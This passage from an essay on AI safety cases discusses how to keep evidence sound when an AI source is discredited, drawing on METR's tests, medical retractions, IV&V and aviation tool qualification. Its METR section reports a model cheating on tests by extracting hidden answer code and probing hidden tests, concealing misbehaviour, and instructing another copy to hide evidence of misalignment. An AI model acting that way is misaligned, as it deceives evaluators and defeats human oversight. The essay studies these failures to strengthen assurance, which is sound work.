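The principle that evidence stands regardless of its author therefore applies to less of a safety case than it seems to. It covers checked proofs, repeated measurements and reproduced failures, but not the specification, the selection of cases or any claim that someone searched thoroughly.

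### Three answers from METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had to decide what to do with test results it could no longer take at face value (METR, 2026). It had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

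GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

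METR tried three ways of scoring those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first treatment is METR's usual method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

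Discarding the suspect runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, although it seems the most neutral choice and treats discredited evidence as if nobody had collected it. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. With the suspect runs discarded, the upper end of the interval is almost 900 times the lower end, compared with eight times when cheating counted as failure.

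Deleting suspect results can also bias what remains. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, honestly solving three, failing two and cheating on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Discarding the five cheating runs leaves three successes out of five, or 60%. If the model cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve, 60% is too high, because most of the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures.

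Counting cheating as failure is cautious when someone is deciding whether a model is good enough to do a job, because it gives credit only for honest work. But it favors the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous, because it gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability. The model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research tasks were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It also did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research, or that it met the highest threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

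Those two sources act as a second leg, though not a fully independent one. The benchmark scores came from the model's developer and describe the same model, which might have cheated there too. Cheating would usually raise a score, so it threatens a claim that the model's ability is limited less than deliberate underperformance would. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but says the public should not rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

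Besides cheating, METR observed that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR is somewhat reassured that people detected this behaviour, because it suggests that they would detect worse. But METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less of it, since they could have learned to avoid detection. On that view, a sudden run of clean results from a discredited source is weak evidence that the source has improved.

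### What happened when researchers removed retracted trials

Medicine has much more experience with removing discredited evidence. A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials to estimate a treatment's effect. If a journal retracts one of the trials, researchers can repeat the calculation without it and see whether the estimate changes, and by how much.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, removed retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses. The direction of the estimated effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, its statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and one or both changed in 20.6%. The size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%.

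About four in five meta-analyses therefore kept both their direction and their significance. This is encouraging for multi-legged arguments, but the typical meta-analysis in the study had one retracted trial, about a sixth of its total, while a company that loses one of two legs loses half of its evidence. Changes were more common in smaller meta-analyses. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with ten studies as with twenty or more.

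Sometimes little or no evidence remained. One comparison of two drugs for nausea after surgery shrank from 19 trials to three, and its estimate moved from a clear advantage for one drug to no clear difference. Another comparison had suggested that one of the drugs did not increase the risk of dizziness, but all eight of its trials were removed, leaving no evidence either way. Every trial had been withdrawn in 5% of the study's meta-analyses.

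The direction of the result changed in 11.6% of meta-analyses of harms, compared with 8.0% of those of benefits. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to harms being rarer and to fewer trials reporting them. Safety cases for AI agents are mostly about rare harms, so 11.6% is probably the better comparison.

The reason for the retraction made little difference. Removing trials with data problems changed the direction of the result in 8.5% of meta-analyses, compared with 8.0% for trials without them. Removing any trial might have caused some of these changes, because small sets of evidence are sensitive to losing one item. The reason for losing trust in a source matters more for deciding what else to remove than for repeating the calculation.

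Smaller studies have reached different conclusions about how much removing retracted data matters. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one sample of 229 meta-analyses in which removing the data made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it changed more than half of the results. It also mentions a meta-analysis that had found fewer deaths among COVID-19 patients who took ivermectin, a finding that no longer held after two papers were excluded.

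The case of Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, is a useful example of how far suspicion should spread. Journals retracted many of his studies of hydroxyethyl starch because there was no evidence of ethical approval and he had probably faked data, according to Retraction Watch's *Does scientific misconduct cause patient harm?* (2013). Ryan Zarychanski and colleagues included seven of his other studies in a meta-analysis of 38 trials. Journals had not retracted these seven because they were published before 1999, and the misconduct investigation did not go back that far, according to MDedge.

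Zarychanski and colleagues calculated the results with and without Boldt's seven studies. With them, patients who received the starch had a risk of death 1.07 times that of other patients. HealthDay gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.00 to 1.14, which just includes 1.00, or no difference. The editorial *Hydroxyethyl starch for intravenous volume replacement* reports that without them the ratio was 1.09, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.17. Boldt's studies supplied only about 5% of the patients in the mortality analysis, but removing them made the borderline evidence of harm clearer.

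In this case, removing a discredited source made the remaining evidence point more strongly to danger. The company should be ready for the same result, because if the AI system's reassuring results had been outweighing a few worrying observations elsewhere, removing them could leave a case that suggests the agent is unsafe. This doesn't always happen, though. Retraction Watch notes that a separate Cochrane review reached the same findings with or without Boldt's studies.

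Several retractions by one author also tend to prompt checks of that author's other papers, and then of the co-authors' papers. Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions*, found that six authors had contributed to 290 of 1,330 retracted trials, or 22%. Investigations of the Japanese researcher Yoshihiro Sato led to his frequent co-author Jun Iwamoto, who now also has dozens of retractions.

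This supports checking all of a source's work once it is found to have cheated or deceived, instead of waiting for each item to show a fault. The 22% probably overstates how concentrated the problem is, because investigators examined these six authors' work so closely. Unretracted work by other people may also be unsound. Lyu and colleagues cite a check of 95 trials in Cochrane reviews that raised concerns about 30 of them. Only two of those 30 had already received a retraction or a formal warning.

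The legs of a safety case can be less independent than the trials in these medical examples. Trials by different research groups usually have separate patients, staff and records, so withdrawing one leaves the others' data intact. Two legs that share an AI-written harness are more like two papers based on the same faked data set. The finding that most meta-analyses kept their direction and significance is therefore relevant if only the automated tests used the harness, but not if both legs did.

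Someone also has to recalculate the remaining support, and in medicine this often doesn't happen. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of affected systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 38% of the affected reviews were published after at least one of the trials they used had been retracted.

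Software could make the update harder to forget. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) presents Certus, a method in which assessors express belief in words, such as "very high belief", and set rules for how belief passes from the evidence to the main claim. The rules can make belief depend on whether evidence is still available, so withdrawing it changes the assessment of every claim above it. Certus can also represent objections to an argument, which Diemert argues existing numerical methods do not handle. But it can only follow links that people have entered, so if nobody recorded that the red team used the AI system's harness, the red team's rating would not change.

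## How can a leg be built to stand without the AI source?

The company could have avoided much of this recalculation by keeping the AI system out of one leg. It could still have used as much AI as it liked in the other. But an AI system can enter a leg at any step from the hazard list to the final total, and no single measure keeps it out of every step.

| Measure | Common cause it removes | Common cause it leaves | Main cost |
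|---|---|---|---|
| People finish a hazard analysis before anyone sees the AI system's list | The AI system's view of what could go wrong | Misunderstandings that people and the AI system share | Expert time, much of it spent on hazards that both find |
| People write a separate harness and oracle | Shared code and a shared standard of failure | A mistaken policy that both oracles follow | Building and maintaining two harnesses |
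| Someone draws cases at random from a population that people defined | The AI system's choice of cases | Kinds of work missing from the population | Running slow or awkward cases in their true proportion |
| A model from a different family does the work | Faults and deceptive behaviour peculiar to one model | Mistakes that most models make | Computing time |
| People repeat a random sample of the AI system's work | Wrong rulings common enough to turn up in the sample | Rare wrong rulings, and anything missing from the records | Human hours |
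| A small trusted program checks a proof | The need to trust the proof's author | Errors in the specification | Writing a precise specification |

### Finishing the human work first

An expert should finish a separate hazard list before seeing the AI system's list, because in Siddique's illustrative figures, an expert who reads the AI system's list first adds very little to it.

This order also matters if the company later stops trusting the AI system and needs evidence that someone else searched thoroughly. An expert who worked first can provide that evidence, because they made a full search without the AI system's help instead of mainly checking its entries. The company should date and lock the human list before anyone opens the AI system's list, or it won't be able to show later which came first.

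The drawback is duplicated effort, since on the same figures about two-thirds of what the expert finds is also on the AI system's list. The expert may also share the AI system's misunderstandings if both work from the same design documents. Talking to the outside contractors would be a better way to learn that they can read the repository than reading those documents.

### A fresh copy and a different model

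AI checkers can also work separately from the system whose work they check. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured how much this helps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small software services and tests for them. A fresh copy of the same model, with no access to the first copy's conversation, then wrote tests from the specification alone. Once those tests were locked, it read the code and added more. Sion and April ran both sets of tests on versions containing 46 planted faults, and repeated the experiment five times for each service.

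The builder's own tests caught about 85% of the faults and the fresh copy's caught about 95%. The builder had usually programmed a subtle rule correctly but never tested it, so its tests would have missed a later change that broke the rule. The improvement was uneven, and on one service both sets of tests caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

Sion and April credit most of the detection to the tests written before the copy saw the code. Their other results make this less clear, because a copy that had the code from the start caught slightly more faults than one that never saw it. All the programs were correct, so reading them could not mislead the checker the way faulty code misled the models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. Starting from the specification helped more clearly in exposing gaps. Sion and April deliberately left five points open in one specification. The model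 asked about two of them in most runs when it started from the specification, and never when it started from the code.

The study also tested a checker from another supplier, GPT-5.5. It caught about 85% of the faults, no more than the builder's own tests did, and it caught no fault more often than the fresh copy of Claude did. With only one pair of models, the study can't separate the effect of changing supplier from a difference in ability.

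A different model can be worth having even if it catches fewer faults. If the company stopped trusting Claude, the tests from both the builder and the fresh copy would be suspect, but GPT-5.5's tests would keep much of their value. How much would depend on why the company stopped trusting Claude. A hidden behaviour peculiar to Claude wouldn't necessarily affect tests from another supplier's model, but GPT-5.5 would probably share a mistake that most models make.

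### A separate harness and a fair draw

Sion and April's study also includes an accidental example of a shared harness failing. The harness ran everybody's tests but could not properly run those written in a common format that needs input values. Sion and April had counted 323 of the checkers' tests as invalid, and this fault accounted for 282 of them. With the fault, the fresh copy's tests would have blocked the release of a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. After Sion and April corrected it, the number fell to eight.

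The fault was detectable during the experiment because it made good programs fail. In one run, the builder rejected the complaints about its program and pointed out that the harness had called the tests wrongly. A harness fault that lets a bad agent pass is less likely to prompt an objection, because the builder has no failure to explain. That is a strong reason to have people write a second harness for a safety case. They should also write its oracle from the company's policy, without looking at the first oracle or the agent's permission settings.

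The test tasks also need to be selected again without the AI system, because a new harness could still run the tasks the AI system chose. People could define the population as every ticket from the past year, then draw tasks at random after the developers have finished changing the agent. A sample of 4,603 would contain about 230 tasks involving passwords, compared with the 20 the AI system chose. If each password task takes an hour to set up, the random sample would take about 210 more hours of work. It would also miss any kind of attack that was absent from last year's tickets, so the company would still need a red team.

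### Repeating a sample by hand

People can check the AI oracle by reading a random sample of the logs it approved. They should draw the sample after its rulings are final, so that it can't behave well only on the logs they will check, and read the logs without seeing its rulings, so that they don't adopt its errors.

If each log takes ten minutes to read, reading all 4,603 would take about 767 hours, and reading 459 would take about 77. If the readers find no breach in the 459, they can claim with 99% confidence that the agent oversteps in less than one task in a hundred, provided that the tasks were representative and the readers miss nothing. If they miss one breach in ten, they would need to read 510 logs to support the same claim.

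That is ten times weaker than the company's original claim. The sample is also a poor way to find rare mistakes by the oracle. If the oracle had wrongly approved five of the 4,603 logs, a random sample of 459 would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time.

### What a small checker can establish

A proof checker lets the company use an AI-written proof without trusting the AI system. Ghanem and Al-Bander give similar credit to any handwritten program with fixed rules that anyone can run without the audited party's help. Such a program shares no model or training data with an AI agent. It may still read the same records through the same connection, so a fault that cuts those records short would affect both. Its programmer may also have misunderstood the requirements in the same way as the person who configured the agent.

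This approach suits the parts of a safety case that people can specify exactly. The company could prove that its permission program never opens the customer database for the agent, but it would struggle to write a formal rule for every harmful thing the agent might do with a ticket it is allowed to read.

### Independent verification and validation

Engineers had rules for independent checking long before AI systems could write tests. In independent verification and validation (IV&V), people outside the development team check that software meets its requirements and serves its intended purpose. In the 2004 edition of the standard IEEE 1012, IEEE (2005), a professional body for engineers, defines IV&V by three kinds of independence:

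- **Technical:** the checkers did not help to develop the software. They form their own understanding of the problem and use their own test tools.
- **Managerial:** the checkers belong to a separate organisation, choose what to test and how, and report their findings without needing the developers' approval.
- **Financial:** an organisation other than the developer controls the checkers' budget, so nobody can divert it to development.

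IEEE (2025) has since published a new edition. *SWE-141*, a page of NASA's software handbook, lists the same three kinds. NASA requires IV&V for several types of project, including human spaceflight and projects that cost more than $1 billion. A project that qualifies but does not receive NASA's funding must pay for IV&V itself or obtain a formal waiver.

The company's red team would count as "internal" IV&V, which compromises all three kinds of independence. IEEE warns that internal checkers can overlook an error because they use the same assumptions or development environment that hid it from the developers. The red team created this risk when it copied the automated tests' set-up code. Checkers are also supposed to choose what they test, so the red team gave up part of its managerial independence when it let the AI system rank its 600 ideas.

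IEEE allows some sharing, for example of a simulation that would cost too much to build twice. The checkers must first test the shared tool for errors that could hide errors in the software. If the red team has to share the simulated network, running the script that always takes the password would be one such test.

The standard's reliance on separate organisations suits general-purpose AI less well, because two firms with different staff, managers and budgets could rent the same AI model. The rule about using separate tools should prevent this, but IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with an extensive history of use from qualification testing. A popular AI model might appear to qualify for this exemption, even though much of its history would come from earlier versions and unrelated tasks.

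Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to AI agents. For technical independence, the checker must not have access to the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and it may use a different model. For managerial independence, the software that runs the builder must not start, configure or stop the checker. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, meaning the checker's objective must not depend on the builder's success. A model rewarded whenever a program passes its tests would fail this condition, regardless of who paid for it.

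### How aviation decides whether to trust a tool

Aviation deals with untrusted tools more directly. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers ask what harm an error in the tool could do and whether anyone checks its output. If they want to rely on unchecked output, they must qualify the tool by producing evidence that it works for that use. DO-330 describes how to do this. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts both standards but does not require them, according to its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

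Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarises the three criteria, which apply to the company's AI system roughly as follows:

| Criterion | What the tool could do | Example at the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put an error into the finished software | The AI system writes the program that enforces permissions |
| 2 | Miss an error, while its result also justifies cutting some other check or development step | The AI oracle approves the logs, so the company cancels a code review |
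| 3 | Miss an error, with no such cut | The AI oracle only replaces people who would have read the logs |

In one of Pothon's examples, a tool generates source code for the most critical class of aircraft software. If nobody checks the code, the tool must meet qualification level 1, the most demanding of five. But if the team generates the code again with a second tool and compares the two versions automatically, the original tool needs no qualification, and the second tool and the comparison program need only level 5. This is Pothon's own interpretation, and an industry forum found the question too controversial to reach a consensus. Unlike qualifying the tool, checking its output doesn't allow the team to cut back on testing.

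The criteria can also apply to an AI system that writes a harness. In *FTP1009 Rev 6*, the Forum for Aeronautical Software says that tools used to build or verify another tool also need qualification if nobody checks their output. This guidance covers tools at levels 1 to 4. A harness that could only miss errors might fall under level 5, so the company would need a stricter rule than aviation's to ensure that someone examined an AI-written one.

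Qualifying a general-purpose AI system would be hard because qualification applies to one version of a tool in one setting. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares aviation certification with AI governance, explains that engineers can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, operating environment and stated requirements are all unchanged. Otherwise the applicant has to show that the earlier evidence still applies. An AI supplier may update its model often, and people use the model for tasks that nobody listed in advance.

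The company would therefore do better to check the AI system's output than to try to qualify the system. Checking works for code, proofs and individual rulings, but it works poorly for a hazard list or a selection of cases, where the most serious error may be an omission. Checking these lists and selections properly means repeating the search, so human time is best spent there.

### Forced diversity in practice

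Separating the legs aims to make their failures independent, while forced diversity aims to do better than independence.

Aviation engineers do something similar with tools. Pothon says that two tools count as dissimilar only if they share no code, such as libraries, and neither can alter the other's output. Even writing both tools in the same programming language may be a problem, because they would then rely on the same compiler. In one arrangement, the second tool reconstructs the design from the generated code so that engineers can compare it with the original.

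The company's automated tests start with a ticket and look at what the agent does. The company could build a second leg that works backwards in the same way, by letting the agent do real work under close supervision and then tracing each connection in the database's own log back to a permission. Unrealistic tasks would undermine the tests but not this leg, which uses real tickets. The second leg fails if the database doesn't record every connection, or if the agent behaves differently under supervision. It would also miss the addresses copied into the repository, which need no database connection.

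It is a separate question whether such a pair of legs would do better than two independent ones. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that engineers would usually be suspicious of that claim about two versions of a system, but they see some reason for optimism about arguments, because people may understand an argument's weaknesses better than those of a complex program.

They also warn that a company that forces diversity may have to assume less in each leg to stop the two from failing together. A leg that assumes less will probably need more evidence to give the same confidence. The automated tests, for example, assume that the sample contains the right mix of routine and password tasks. If the company assumes nothing about the mix, it must show that the agent oversteps less than once in a thousand tasks of each kind. That takes 4,603 clean tasks of each kind, which doubles the total and requires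 20 times as many password tasks as a random sample would contain.

To survive the loss of a source, the company should keep all of that source's work in one leg. Suppose it instead forced diversity by using the AI system as the oracle in one leg, because the system doesn't get tired, and as a source of attack ideas in the other, because it knows so many. This might reduce ordinary mistakes in both legs, but discrediting the AI system would then damage both at once, as it did when they shared an AI-written harness.

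### Can a human leg keep pace?

Safety work took a lot of labor even when people wrote all the software. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a safety-critical system on the Paris railway with about 20,000 lines of code, which took 100 person-years to assure, or about 200 lines per person per year.

Sion and April argue that line-by-line review can't keep pace with the code that AI agents produce. They propose that people instead control a "verification contract", which lists what a team must demonstrate before release and what evidence it needs. The contract grows with the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code, and a person still makes the final decision. Their experiment did not test this proposal, because they gave the checkers the specification directly and produced no contracts.

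Ghanem and Al-Bander provide the strongest argument for the other side. In their model, adding reviewers that share a component can't reduce missed faults below the level that the component causes. Likewise, if every leg depends on one AI model, the company loses them all when it stops trusting that model, no matter how easily the AI could have produced more evidence.

This is a reason to build a leg without that model, but people need not build all of it. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their top grade for shared components to a combination of fixed-rule checks and models from several suppliers, though they insist that a named person with the authority to withhold approval issues the final opinion. Siddique's concern about AI-made hazard lists is a better reason for people to do some of the work themselves, since a reviewer who only approves AI output may lose the ability to see what is missing.

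Neither paper reports a measurement of the human hours needed for a separate leg. Sion and April report token use, which was roughly 67,000 to 126,000 tokens per run for the independent checks. Tokens are the small units of text that models process. The external review of DeepMind's safety case gives some idea of the human effort. Its six part-time reviewers spent about 78 working days in total, although they critiqued the argument rather than producing new tests. Reading all 4,603 of the company's logs would take about 96 eight-hour days.

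The human work does not have to grow with the AI system's output. The company needs 4,603 clean tasks to support its claim whether the AI system wrote ten thousand lines of code or ten million. A stricter claim takes more work, and a limit of one breach in ten thousand tasks would require about 46,000 logs and 7,700 hours of reading. The company must also start the reading again whenever the agent changes substantially. If it replaced the agent's underlying model every month, it would need about five people reading logs full time to support its original claim.

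Cho and Gupta suggest saving effort by repeating only the checks that a change could affect. In their constructed example, a change to a tax calculation affects three of twelve checks, so the team avoids repeating nine but has to work out which checks depend on what. This would help if the company changed one permission, but a new underlying model could alter the agent's behaviour on any task and leave few earlier results that the company could reuse.

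A company that can't afford the full human leg could still build a smaller one. With 77 hours of reading, a separate harness and a fair sample, people could support a claim of less than one breach in a hundred tasks without the AI system's help. The company could decide in advance what the agent may do if that is the only claim left, such as reading tickets but not changing code.
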